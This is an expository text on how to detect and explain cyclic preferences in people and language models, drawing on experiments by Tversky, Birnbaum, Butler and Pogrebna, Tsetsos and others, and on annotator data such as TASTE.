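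The triangle inequality can also fail for someone whose preferences are consistent. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) describe a chooser who always prefers A to B to C but makes mistakes. She errs 5% of the time on A against B, 5% on B against C and 25% on A against C. Her rates of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are therefore 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15, above the inequality's limit of 2.

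For a chooser with one fixed ranking, the sum exceeds 2 only if the error rate on A against C is greater than the other two error rates combined. This is unusual, since people generally make fewer mistakes when the options are further apart. But it could happen if A and C differ in several ways that make them hard to compare, while each is easy to compare with B.

*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives an example of the opposite failure, in which a person has cyclic preferences most of the time but passes both tests. The example is the third row in this table.

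| Chooser | A over B | B over C | C over A | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB | 67% | 67% | 67% | Violated | Satisfied |
| Always ranks ABC, errs 5%, 5% and 25% | 95% | 95% | 25% | Satisfied | Violated |
| Spends a third of the time each on the cycle, the reverse cycle and the ranking ABC | 67% | 67% | 33% | Satisfied | Satisfied |
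| Always has the cycle, errs 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | Violated | Violated |

Failing both tests on the same loop is stronger evidence of cyclic preferences than failing either one. Suppose a chooser switches among consistent rankings and also makes errors, and that her error rate on each pair is below one half and doesn't depend on which option she prefers. These errors pull every choice rate towards one half. If all three rates around the loop are above one half, her rates without errors would be at least as high, and those can't add up to more than 2 if her rankings are consistent. So if her long-run choice rates all exceed one half and add up to more than 2, she must have cyclic preferences at least some of the time, unless her errors favour particular options.

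### Estimating errors from repeated answers

Birnbaum's true-and-error model estimates the error rates instead of making assumptions about their size. A person answers each question twice within a short session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that her true preference stays the same during the session, so if her two answers differ, one of them must be a mistake. If she errs with probability e each time, independently, then

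probability of two different answers = 2e(1 − e)

A person who reverses herself on 18% of the repeated questions has an error rate of 10%. The analyst estimates a separate rate for each pair of options, so it is not a problem if some pairs produce more errors than others.

Three options give three questions and eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are cyclic. Two rounds of answers give 64 combinations. The analyst uses their frequencies to estimate the three error rates and how often the person truly has each of the eight patterns. The analyst then refits the model without the two cyclic patterns. If the fit becomes significantly worse, errors and changing rankings are not enough to explain the answers.

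The chooser with error rates of 5%, 5% and 25% shows why this works. She gives a cyclic set of answers whenever she errs only on A against C, which happens in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.25 = 22.6% of rounds. She gives the same cyclic answers twice in only about 5% of sessions. Someone who truly had the cycle in 22.6% of sessions and rarely made mistakes would repeat it in nearly all of those sessions.

The method assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgment. If people remember their first answer and copy it, the analyst will underestimate the error rate and may mistake a repeated error for a preference. Any error that a person makes every time, such as overlooking the same detail, has the same effect. In this model, a "true" preference is one that a person expresses reliably within a session, whether or not she would endorse it.

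### Butler and Pogrebna's experiment

In 2018, Butler and Pogrebna published an experiment with a different kind of gamble. Each gamble had three equally likely prizes, and in one set of three the prizes in pounds were:

- X: 15, 15 or 3
- Y: 10, 10 or 10
- Z: 27, 5 or 5

If the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A hundred people made these pairwise choices for 11 such sets of gambles, ranked the gambles in each set, and then made the same choices again.

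The result was nearly the reverse of the prediction. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) reports that, for this set, 26 people chose in the opposite cycle (Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z) both times, and nobody chose in the predicted cycle both times.

Birnbaum estimated that 51% of people truly had the opposite cycle in this set, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 62%. The estimates for two other sets were 34% and 38%. Averaged over all 11 sets, the opposite cycle accounted for about 18% of true patterns and the predicted one for about 11%. Birnbaum rejected a version of the model without cycles at the 1% level in eight of the 11 sets.

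The estimate of 51% is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The number of people who gave the opposite cycle fell from 59 in the first round to 39 in the second, perhaps because the ranking task in between had led them to order the gambles consistently. The model assumes that true preferences did not change between rounds, and it fits this set badly. It also estimates 37% for the predicted cycle, even though nobody repeated that cycle. The sets with estimates of 34% and 38% are better evidence because the model fits them well.

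A group experiment can't show whether a few people have cycles most of the time or many people have them occasionally. In a 2021 study, Birnbaum therefore gave four of the sets to 24 students, who answered every question twice in each of 30 short sessions. He excluded two who had answered almost at random. Of the other 22, seven had significant cycles at least part of the time, and cycles made up about 14% of the estimated true patterns.

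The seven students differed widely. One gave the predicted cycle about 95% of the time in all four sets. Another gave it in 110 out of 120 opportunities in two of the sets, but almost always followed a consistent ranking in the other two. A third gave mostly consistent answers at first, then gave the cycle every time in all four sets during the last eight sessions. This student's overall choice rates satisfied the triangle inequality in every set and weak stochastic transitivity in three of the four, so an analyst who looked only at those rates would probably have missed the cycle, which is obvious in the session-by-session record.

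Students also reversed their answers less often within a session (13.5% of the time) than between sessions (18.1%), and most reversed them more often as the sessions got further apart. This violates the assumption in Regenwetter and colleagues' significance test that answers are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

Cycles that repeat within one experiment may not appear in another. For the gambles listed above, the estimated share of people with the opposite cycle was 51% in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment and 2% in Birnbaum's. Birnbaum sampled a different population, left out the ranking task and used a single draw to determine the prizes of both gambles. Any of these changes could have caused the difference. An analyst who wants to know whether a cycle will persist when a system is used should therefore repeat the questions under the conditions in which it will be used.

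### Response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the speed of each choice as further evidence. When people are close to indifferent, they tend to decide slowly and make the most mistakes. If someone chooses A quickly and B slowly, the choices of B are more likely to be the errors.

Their condition compares the two options at every possible time limit. The data reveal a preference for A over B if, for every time t,

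P(A over B) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B over A) × F_B(t)

where F_A(t) is the share of the person's choices of A that took no longer than t, and F_B(t) is the same for B. In other words, whatever the deadline, she must have chosen A before it at least as often as B. A revealed violation is a cycle in which every link meets this condition and at least one link is strict.

The proof assumes that the strength of a person's preference varies randomly around an average for each pair. On each occasion, the sign of the strength determines which option she chooses, and its size determines how fast she chooses. Choices made before a deadline are therefore those in which the size of the strength is above some level. The condition requires that, for every level, preferences for A above that level are at least as common as preferences for B above it, so the average strength favours A or is zero. The fluctuations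 need not be symmetric, but they must average zero for each pair. A stronger preference must also always mean a faster choice, with the same relationship between strength and speed for both options.

Under these assumptions, the method gives the right answer for the adviser. On the two days when she prefers A to B, A is one position ahead of B in her ranking. On the third day her ranking is BCA, so B is two positions ahead of A. If a bigger gap makes her choose faster, her fastest choices favour B and the condition fails, even though she picks A two-thirds of the time. But if she needs the same time every day to see which place is nearest, she will have chosen A more often than B by every deadline. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the method would report a cycle although she follows a consistent ranking each day.

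Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments with gambles. In one, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people chose between the gambles in 20 pairs, seeing each pair 48 times. In the other, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people compared five gambles much like Tversky's while having their brains scanned, seeing each of the ten possible pairs 20 times. The figures are averages across participants.

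| Measure | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles that violate weak stochastic transitivity | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| Share of these violations with only fast choices | 54% | 90% |
| Possible cycles in which the method reveals every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of these fully revealed cases that are violations | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Share of all violations of weak stochastic transitivity that are revealed violations | 19.2% | 39.6% |

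The two 19.2% figures measure different things and are equal by coincidence. Multiplying the third row by the fourth suggests that revealed violations make up roughly 4% of all possible cycles in the first experiment and 7.5% in the second.

The figures of 54% and 90% come from a rougher calculation that counts a choice as fast if the person's average time for that pair is below her median time for all decisions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offer it as an illustration, and it probably overstates the case. In the Kalenscher data, violations with only fast choices make up 13.9% of all possible cycles. Five gambles can form 37 cycles, and any five of the ten pairs form at most three of these, or 8%. More than half the pairs must therefore have counted as fast for at least some participants, which makes an all-fast violation less surprising.

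The stricter figures also make no allowance for sampling error. The proof concerns a person's true choice rates and response times, but the analysis applies its condition to estimates from a limited number of choices. Suppose someone has no preference between two options and her speed is unrelated to her choice. If we order 20 of her answers from fastest to slowest, there is about a 35% chance that one option will have been chosen at least as often as the other at every point in the sequence, which the analysis would count as a revealed preference. When this happens by chance on all three pairs of a triple, the three preferences form a cycle one time in four.

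In one of the paper's own examples, a participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 13 of 20 choices, the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 18 of 20, and the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 12 of 20. All three links meet the condition, but someone with no preference between the $400 and $450 gambles would choose the $450 one at least 12 times out of 20 about a quarter of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model of consistent preferences with noise can explain the revealed violations. This would follow if the estimates were exact, but with 20 answers per pair, some of the violations could be due to chance.

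Other analyses of the Kalenscher data also suggest that a minority of participants had cycles, but estimates of its size differ. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' review, Brown and colleagues found that models allowing cycles fitted 7 of the 30 participants best, a fixed ranking with errors fitted 8 best, and changing rankings fitted 6 best. Ranyard and colleagues found that a model allowing cycles fitted 14 of the 30 well.

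### Language models as choosers

Researchers can similarly ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for many pairs of outcomes and estimated how often three outcomes drawn at random formed a cycle. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and in the largest models they made up less than 1% of triples, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce.

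The order of the options matters a great deal in such tests. A model that always picks the first option listed will choose A when asked "A or B?", B when asked "B or C?" and C when asked "C or A?". This cycle will recur every time the questions are repeated. It disappears if the researcher also asks each question in the reverse order and averages the answers, because each option in a pair is then chosen half the time. Mazeika and colleagues presented the options in both orders, so a lucky ordering alone does not explain their low rate of cycles.

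With randomness switched off, a language model will normally give the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the prompt adds no information. With randomness on, repeated answers give a precise estimate of the choice rate, but only for that wording. Asking the question again in different words and with the options swapped is a better equivalent of Birnbaum's second round. The estimated error rate then includes the model's sensitivity to wording, and a cycle counts as stable only if it still appears after these changes.

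A low rate of cycles among random triples also doesn't rule out cycles in particular places. Most random outcomes differ so much in value that choosing between them is easy. Tversky found cycles by building chains of options in which neighbours were nearly equal but small differences added up, and he found fewer when he changed the spacing. To test a model for such cycles, a researcher would have to build similar chains, in which the model has only weak preferences between neighbouring options.

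## Looking for missing attributes and missing context

Once a cycle has recurred under repeated questioning, the next step is to find its cause. Often the analyst has left out a feature of the options that the person cares about or a circumstance that changes what she wants. But some cycles remain even when the description is complete, and these come from the way she compares the options.

### Choosing what wins on most attributes

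Suppose a flat-hunter ranks three flats on price, location and size, with 1 as the best.

| Flat | Price | Location | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If she picks whichever of two flats is better on more attributes, she takes A over B for price and location, B over C for price and size, and C over A for location and size. If she instead adds up each flat's ranks with equal weight, all three tie at 6. The rankings have the same pattern as Condorcet's voting paradox, with attributes in place of voters.

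The projection also gives the three flats equal scores, so here it agrees with equal weighting. But ranks leave out how far apart the flats are. Suppose she would pay £300 a month for C's better location and no more than £50 for any other difference in the table. C is then the best flat for her, but counting attributes still produces the same cycle, and the projection still produces a tie.

*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) reports an experiment with this structure, in which 62 college students chose among three hypothetical marriage partners. A was very intelligent, plain and well off, B was intelligent, very good looking and poor, and C was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, and all 17 chose A over B, B over C and C over A, as the counting rule predicts. Twenty-one of the other 45 students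 ranked the partners by intelligence.

Mistakes probably don't explain all 17 cycles. A student who ranked by intelligence and slipped only on A against C would produce the same cycle. But if all 17 had done this, 38 students would have ranked by intelligence, and 17 of them would have slipped on the pair with the largest gap in intelligence. May concluded that utility theory can't describe individual preferences even approximately in many economic situations. This seems too strong, since nearly three quarters of his students had consistent preferences and the choices were hypothetical.

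Requiring a larger majority makes cycles rarer but doesn't rule them out. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) considers someone who picks one option over another if it is better on at least 11 of 12 attributes. No attribute can improve at every step of a cycle, so each of the 12 must get worse at least once. The rule allows only one attribute to get worse per step, so a cycle needs at least 12 options.

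### When differences do not add up

Counting wins is a special case of the additive difference model, which Tversky proposed in 1969. The person judges how much better or worse A is than B on each attribute and adds up the judgments:

strength of A over B = f₁(d₁) + f₂(d₂) + f₃(d₃) + …

Here d₁ is the difference between A's and B's values on the first attribute, and the function f₁ determines how much that difference counts in the choice. An advantage and a disadvantage of equal size on the same attribute cancel, so f(−d) = −f(d).

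*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) sets out Tversky's conditions for the model to be transitive. With three or more attributes, every f must be linear, so that doubling a difference doubles its weight. With two attributes, the functions may be curved, but they must have the same shape up to a change of scale, so that f₁(d) = f₂(td) for some positive t. With one attribute, the preferences are always transitive.

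The flats show why linearity matters. On price, A is one rank above B, B is one above C, and C is two below A. With a linear function, price contributes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 to the curl. The counting rule counts every win as 1, so price contributes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Location and size also contribute 1 each, which gives a curl of 3. A square-root function gives a weaker cycle in the same direction, because each attribute contributes 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59. If the weight grows with the square of the difference, each attribute contributes 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 and the cycle runs the other way. The direction of a cycle can therefore indicate whether the person underweights or overweights large differences relative to a linear rule.

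By Tversky's theorem, if f is curved, some possible options would form a cycle, though not every set of options contains one. Cycles arise when the weight of a difference depends on how large that difference is. The ordinary idea that extra space matters less in a large flat than in a small one does not by itself lead to cycles, because the analyst can build it into the value of each flat's size before taking differences.

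Another rule ignores small differences on the most important attribute. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are imprecise, so he treats candidates within three points of each other as equal and hires the more experienced one. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give three candidates:

| Candidate | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 115 | 7 |
| Y | 117 | 3 |
| Z | 120 | 0 |

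The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z for their experience, but Z over X because the gap in intelligence is five points. The rule has a sensible motive, but it treats a three-point gap as no evidence when it is weak evidence. Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare such rules to rounding in arithmetic, which is reasonable if the effort saved is worth the occasional inconsistency. On this view, a single score could express how the employer values intelligence and experience, and the cycle is a side effect of the shortcut.

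Missing information can also cause cycles. Slovic and MacPhillamy found in 1974 that people give extra weight to attributes they know for both options. Suppose one student has an A in English and a B in maths, a second has a B in English and an A in history, and a third has an A in maths and a B in history. Each pair has one subject in common. Someone who relies mainly on the shared subject will prefer the first student to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The obvious remedy is to find out each student's missing grade and ask again.

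### Weighing differences or ignoring small ones

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, tested which kind of rule better explains choices among Tversky's gambles. Their additive difference model has two parameters:

log-odds of choosing the larger prize = a + b × (steps between the gambles)

Neighbouring gambles are one step apart, and the two extremes are four steps apart. For Tversky's first student, a is 2.52 and b is −0.98. The model therefore predicts that he chooses the gamble with the larger prize in 82% of choices between neighbours but 20% of choices between the extremes. The competing threshold model has one constant choice rate for small gaps and another for large ones.

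They compared both models with alternatives, including some that require consistent preferences, using the choices of 90 people in Tversky's experiment and four replications. For 41 people, the best-supported model was one of the two, with fitted values that violate weak stochastic transitivity. Among these 41, the evidence favoured the additive difference model for 31 and the threshold model for 4, and was inconclusive for 6. The figure of 41 can't be used to estimate how common cycles are, because 13 of the 90 people were selected using pretests that predicted cycles.

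For 15 of the 41, the fitted choice rates satisfy the triangle inequality, so changing rankings could also explain them. The comparison favours the cyclic models in these cases because they make more specific predictions, which is weaker evidence than a violation of the inequality. The evidence against the threshold model is also weaker than it looks. If a person's threshold varies from one choice to the next, her average choice rate will change gradually with the size of the gap, much as the additive difference model predicts.

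The pattern also carried over to other choices, which is a stronger result. In four of the experiments, Ranyard and colleagues could use pretests or a separate set of choices to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. The best-supported model implied a violation for 20 of the 29 people predicted to violate it, but for only 5 of the 31 predicted not to. In the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, only 2 of 6 predictions were right.

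The fitted cycles all ran in the direction Tversky expected, with people choosing the larger prize between neighbouring gambles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, who used response times to find cycles, describe common cases that run the other way. People repeatedly accept a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accept a much lower chance for a much larger prize, which returns them to their original gamble. One of the two data sets in that study used different gambles, which may explain the difference. Either way, no single exchange rate between prizes and chances describes these people, because they accept small trade-offs at a rate they reject when those trade-offs are combined.

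### When the rejected option matters

In the models above, a difference matters because of how the person processes it, but sometimes she cares about the comparison itself. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three gambles whose prizes depend on which of three equally likely events occurs.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
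| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

Standard theories treat the gambles as equally good, because each offers the same prizes with the same chances. But the gambler may compare what she wins with what the other gamble would have paid. A pays $100 more than B in two events and $200 less in the third. If two gains of $100 matter more to her than one loss of $200, she will choose A over B, and by the same reasoning B over C and C over A.

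Regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, builds this comparison into utility. If the person receives x and would have received y from the other option, her satisfaction is

u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y))

where u is the value of an outcome that she gets without choosing it, and R adds rejoicing if she chose well or subtracts regret if she chose badly. She picks the gamble with the higher average satisfaction. Mathematically this is an additive difference model in which the events play the part of attributes. But the two have different implications for her values, because avoiding regret may be one of her aims. An analyst could test for regret by not revealing what the rejected gamble would have paid. If the cycle comes from regret, it should then weaken.

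Fishburn's skew-symmetric utility is more general. It replaces the score of each option with a function v of two options, where v(x, y) = −v(y, x), and the person prefers x to y if v(x, y) is positive. Ordinary utility is the special case v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). For gambles, Fishburn averages v over every pairing of a prize from one gamble with a prize from the other, weighted by their probabilities. The person is then indifferent between two gambles with the same prizes and probabilities, so the theory predicts no cycle in the table above. It allows cycles among gambles with different prizes. For example, v(x, y) could be 1 whenever x is the larger prize, which describes a person who picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more than the other.

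If the analyst fits a separate v to every pair of options, the theory can reproduce any set of preference strengths, so a good fit doesn't explain the preferences. The theory becomes testable when the analyst estimates v from some gambles and uses it to predict choices among others.

A person with an ordinary objective can still choose in a cycle. Suppose runner A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 65% of the time. A bettor who only wants to win will back A against B, B against C and C against A. These choices form a cycle if the options are taken to be runners, but she is choosing between bets, and a bet on A against B has a different chance of winning from a bet on A against C. Scoring each bet by its chance of winning explains all her choices.

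The statistician Colin Blyth suggested that the same reasoning could apply to pies. If apple pie is usually tastier than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple, a person might reasonably choose between each pair accordingly. Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that a person may aim to pick whichever of two pies is more likely to be better, but they doubt that many people do. A gambler is paid for beating the alternative, whereas someone eating a pie mostly cares how good it is. She would rather have a delicious pie that is second best on the tray than a poor one that is the best available.

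### Menus and circumstances

Sen argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. For example, a guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host puts her in the most comfortable chair, but she may not want to take it herself.

Manners can produce a cycle. Suppose a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for someone else. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but she takes the small apple over the big one because taking the bigger of two apples would look greedy. Her choices are cyclic if the analyst records only the fruit, but consistent if the analyst also records whether taking the big apple would look greedy.

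A menu can also carry information. In Luce and Raiffa's 1957 example, a diner picks another dish over steak when the menu lists only those two, but switches to steak when it also lists frog's legs. The longer menu suggests that the kitchen is good enough to cook a steak properly. Sen calls this the epistemic value of the menu. Pairwise choices can't reveal this reversal, since every menu has two items. But if the pairs come from different restaurants, and the diner trusts some kitchens more than others, the combined record could contain a cycle.

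The relevant circumstance may have nothing to do with the options. The adviser's choices of meeting place, for example, become consistent once the analyst records the day.

### Refitting the scores within each context

An analyst who suspects such a circumstance can add it to the data and fit separate scores for each context. Suppose the adviser is now less exact. On any day, she picks the nearer of two places 75% of the time if they are next to each other in that day's ranking, and 90% of the time if they are two positions apart. These rates correspond to log-odds of 1.1 and 2.2, so the Bradley–Terry model fits each day perfectly. Over the three days combined, she chooses A over B about 53% of the time, and B over C and C over A equally often.

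| Fitted model | Free numbers | Correct predictions of new choices |
|---|---|---|
| One score per place | 2 | 50% |
| One strength per pair, which allows a cycle | 3 | 53% |
| One score per place for each day | 6 | 80% |

The second model predicts slightly better than the first, so the cycle is real in the sense that it recurs. The third model predicts far better than either and leaves no cyclic component within any day. With real data, the procedure has four steps:

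1. Choose a context variable that could plausibly affect the choices, before checking whether it removes the cycle.
2. Divide the choices at random into two halves, each with data on every pair in every context.
3. Fit one set of scores to the first half as a whole and another set to each context within it, then compare how well they predict the second half.
4. Measure the cyclic component within each context in both halves, and compare its size with that in the data as a whole.

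Dividing the data in the fourth step increases the noise. With 1,000 choices per pair, the adviser's overall curl is 0.40 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Within a single day, the standard deviation is about 0.26. Comparing squared sizes directly would therefore make the division by day look worse than it is. One solution is to multiply the two halves' cyclic components pair by pair and sum the products. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average, and the sum estimates the squared size of the true component.

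It also helps to repeat the procedure with the context labels shuffled at random. If the shuffled labels reduce the cyclic component as much as the real ones do, the context explains nothing. An analyst who tries dozens of variables should keep a third, separate portion of the data for testing the best one, because some variable is likely to look useful by chance.

Recording a context can remove a cycle and still leave a large cyclic component. Suppose the adviser errs exactly 10% of the time on every pair, however far apart the places are. Recording the day then raises her curl from about 1.6 over the whole week to 2.2 within each day, even though the preferences within each day follow a ranking and the cyclic share falls from 100% to 11%. The analyst should therefore check the direction of the preferences and the cyclic share as well as the absolute size of the curl.

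If the same cycle appears in every context, the variable is probably not the cause. The flat-hunter who counts attributes would show the same cycle every day of the week. The analyst would do better to record the attributes and test whether an additive difference model with curved functions predicts her new choices, including choices among flats she has not seen.

An analyst can always eliminate cycles by treating each pair of options as its own context. No context then contains a closed loop, so the cyclic component is zero whatever the person chooses. That makes the result meaningless, and it raises the question of which distinctions between contexts an analyst may draw.

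### How finely to describe the options

Broome (1993) raises the same difficulty for theories of rationality in *Can a Humean be moderate?*. His character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering.

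Maurice can defend himself by distinguishing staying at home after turning down Rome from staying at home after turning down mountaineering, which would be cowardly. His preferences then form a consistent order, from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

But anyone with cyclic preferences can use this defence. If "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" always count as different options, no option appears in more than one pair, so cycles are impossible and the transitivity requirement rules out no pattern of choices.

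Broome's answer is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence then depends on whether the rejected alternative makes a difference that it is rational to care about, such as making his choice cowardly. This lets transitivity constrain preferences again, but someone has to judge what may rationally matter. Broome concludes that the need for this judgement undermines the moderate Humean view, which holds that rationality requires consistent preferences but places no other limits on them.

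*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) disputes that conclusion. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the agent, and so provides no test of whether a description is legitimate. A Humean can accept this and look elsewhere for an account of good descriptions. The disagreement is about whether the agent's own concerns can settle which distinctions count, or whether some concerns are irrational even if she sincerely holds them.

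Someone inferring an objective can partly test a proposed attribute by checking what it predicts about other choices. If Maurice cares about cowardice, he should also avoid the timid option in choices that have nothing to do with holidays. A single attribute for cowardice applies to many pairs, so it could turn out to be wrong, whereas a separate label for each pair can't be wrong because it predicts nothing about new pairs.

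But a distinction can predict choices well without reflecting what the agent values. If a language model tends to pick the first option listed, for example, recording the order of the options explains its cycles and predicts its next choices. Yet "A when listed first" is hardly a better outcome than "A when listed second", so Broome's limit rules out this distinction even though it predicts choices well. The order therefore belongs in the model of how the agent chooses, but not in the objective.

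### A repeatable cycle that comes from processing

It is usually hard to show that a person's cycle doesn't reflect her values, because nobody else knows what she values. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by using a task with a correct answer. In their first experiment, 28 people watched two streams of nine bars, side by side, and had to say which had the taller bars on average. They could earn a bonus for accurate answers.

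Some trials used three streams, A, B and C, with equal averages. A had the taller bar in six of the nine comparisons with B, B in six of the nine with C, and C in six of the nine with A. Participants chose the more frequent winner 61% to 63% of the time, so their choices formed a cycle even though no stream was better than another.

In a further experiment, the bars represented job candidates' scores for intelligence, motivation and experience, and 21 people judged the same three candidates many times. Eleven of them significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, but only three violated the triangle inequality. The choice rates therefore don't show whether most of the 11 had a fixed cycle or changing rankings. Either way, the cycle can't reflect a difference in the candidates' average scores, because those were equal.

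Tsetsos and colleagues explain the cycles by selective integration. The person takes in the attributes one at a time and keeps a running total for each option, but gives less weight to whichever value is lower on that attribute. If each of the three flats gets 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, every flat totals 6. But if the lower value in each comparison counts for half, A beats B by 5.5 (3 + 2 + 0.5) to 4.5 (1 + 0.5 + 3). B beats C and C beats A by the same margin.

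Discarding information in this way can improve accuracy if the running totals are noisy. Suppose one option scores 5 on each of three attributes and another scores 4 on each. The totals are 15 and 12, a gap of 3. Halving the lower values changes the totals to 15 and 6, a gap of 9. If random error in the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of 6, the person picks the better option 69% of the time with a gap of 3 and 93% of the time with a gap of 9.

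The process sometimes favours the wrong option. Scores of 7, 4 and 4 add up to more than scores of 4, 5 and 5, but halving the lower score in each pair gives 11 for the first option and 12 for the second. In simulations, Tsetsos and colleagues found that the benefit outweighed these errors when noise arose while the totals were building up. Without such noise, giving every value full weight worked best. More noise in the values themselves also made discounting less useful.

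The argument assumes that the brain can't amplify both options' values until the noise becomes negligible. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that strong enough amplification could do better, but they consider it implausible because of the energy neural activity uses. Across their four experiments, people with noisier totals also discounted the lower values more, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.81. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reports a similar correlation of at least 0.43 among 144 people. These correlations are consistent with people discounting to compensate for noise, but they don't establish that noise causes the discounting.

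Giving people more time may not remove such cycles. When Tsetsos and colleagues slowed the bars to one pair per second, the preference for the frequent winner was about as strong as before, and stronger with 12 pairs than with 6.

The projection correctly gives the three equal streams the same score, but it doesn't remove every distortion caused by selective integration. The process also favours options whose values vary widely, since their high values count in full and their low ones count for less. In the first experiment, people were 23 percentage points more accurate when the better stream was the more variable one. This bias can raise an option's results against all its rivals, so it becomes part of the consistent component and remains in the fitted scores after the analyst discards the cycle.

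## Separating disagreement among annotators from cycles within one person

When answers pooled from many annotators form a cycle, an analyst needs a record of who gave which answers to tell whether the annotators disagreed with each other or individuals gave cyclic answers.

### Checking each annotator

The test requires annotators who have each judged all three pairs in a triangle. Suppose 100 annotators do this for answers A, B and C.

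| Annotator's answers | Number of annotators | Contribution of each to the curl |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking ABC | 35 | +1 |
| Ranking BCA | 25 | +1 |
| Ranking CAB | 25 | +1 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 15 | +3 |

Among 100 annotators, 15 of whom have cyclic preferences, A beats B by 75 to 25, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 65 to 35. The winning margins add up to 50 + 50 + 30 = 130. In Zwicker's analysis, each consistent annotator adds 1 or −1 to this sum, and each cyclic annotator adds 3 or −3. Here the cyclic annotators contribute 45 and the consistent ones contribute 85, or about 65% of the total. Without the cyclic annotators, the majorities would be 60 to 25, 60 to 25 and 50 to 35, which still form a cycle, so disagreement alone is enough to produce it. This calculation doesn't work for log-odds because, unlike vote margins, they don't add up across people.

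Some of the 15 may have given cyclic answers by mistake. An annotator who has a consistent ranking but errs independently on each pair with probability e gives cyclic answers with probability e(1 − e). With an error rate of 10%, about 9 in 100 consistent annotators would look cyclic. Asking the 15 again would identify most of those who made a mistake.

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with the necessary structure. For each prompt, five professional designers compared all six pairs among four AI-generated designs on each of nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The majority preferences contained a cycle for between 6% and 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, but no individual designer had a cycle in the released data.

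At face value, this means that every pooled cycle came from disagreement, but the procedure may have removed individual inconsistencies before they reached the dataset. The designers kept choosing "until their ranking was settled", and an error rate of only 1% would otherwise have made about 140 of the 14,400 individual triangles cyclic.

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the designers didn't form factions with incompatible tastes. Five random rankings of four options produce a cycle 21% of the time, and Zhu and colleagues expect factions to produce cycles even more often. This doesn't follow, because if five people split into two factions that each share a ranking, the larger faction has at least three members. Its ranking wins every comparison, so there is no cycle.

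When annotators are identified, a more direct test is to check whether the same people keep agreeing with each other. Zhu and colleagues found that in each group of five, one designer belonged to the most-disagreeing pair on most criteria. This pattern looks more like a lone dissenter than a faction.

### When identities are missing

Many datasets don't permit these checks. Zhu and colleagues note that the public release of ImageReward, a dataset of preferences between AI-generated images, omits annotator identities. In the training data of HPSv2, another such dataset, each comparison has only one annotator. Recording identities doesn't help if each person judges a single pair, because nobody judges all three pairs among three items.

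Pooled choice rates still put a lower limit on the share of people with cyclic answers, by an extension of the triangle inequality. If a share q of people have the cycle, they agree with all three of its links instead of at most two, so

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

so q is at least the sum of the three rates minus 2. For the 100 annotators, the sum is 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.65 = 2.15, so at least 15% must have given cyclic answers. Here the limit equals the true share, because every consistent annotator agrees with two links. Usually it will be too low.

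If the sum is 2 or less, the limit doesn't show that anyone has cyclic answers. When all three rates are two-thirds, the share of people with cyclic answers could be anything from zero to 100%. Condorcet's three rankings produce these rates, and so does a population in which two-thirds have the cycle and one-third have its reverse.

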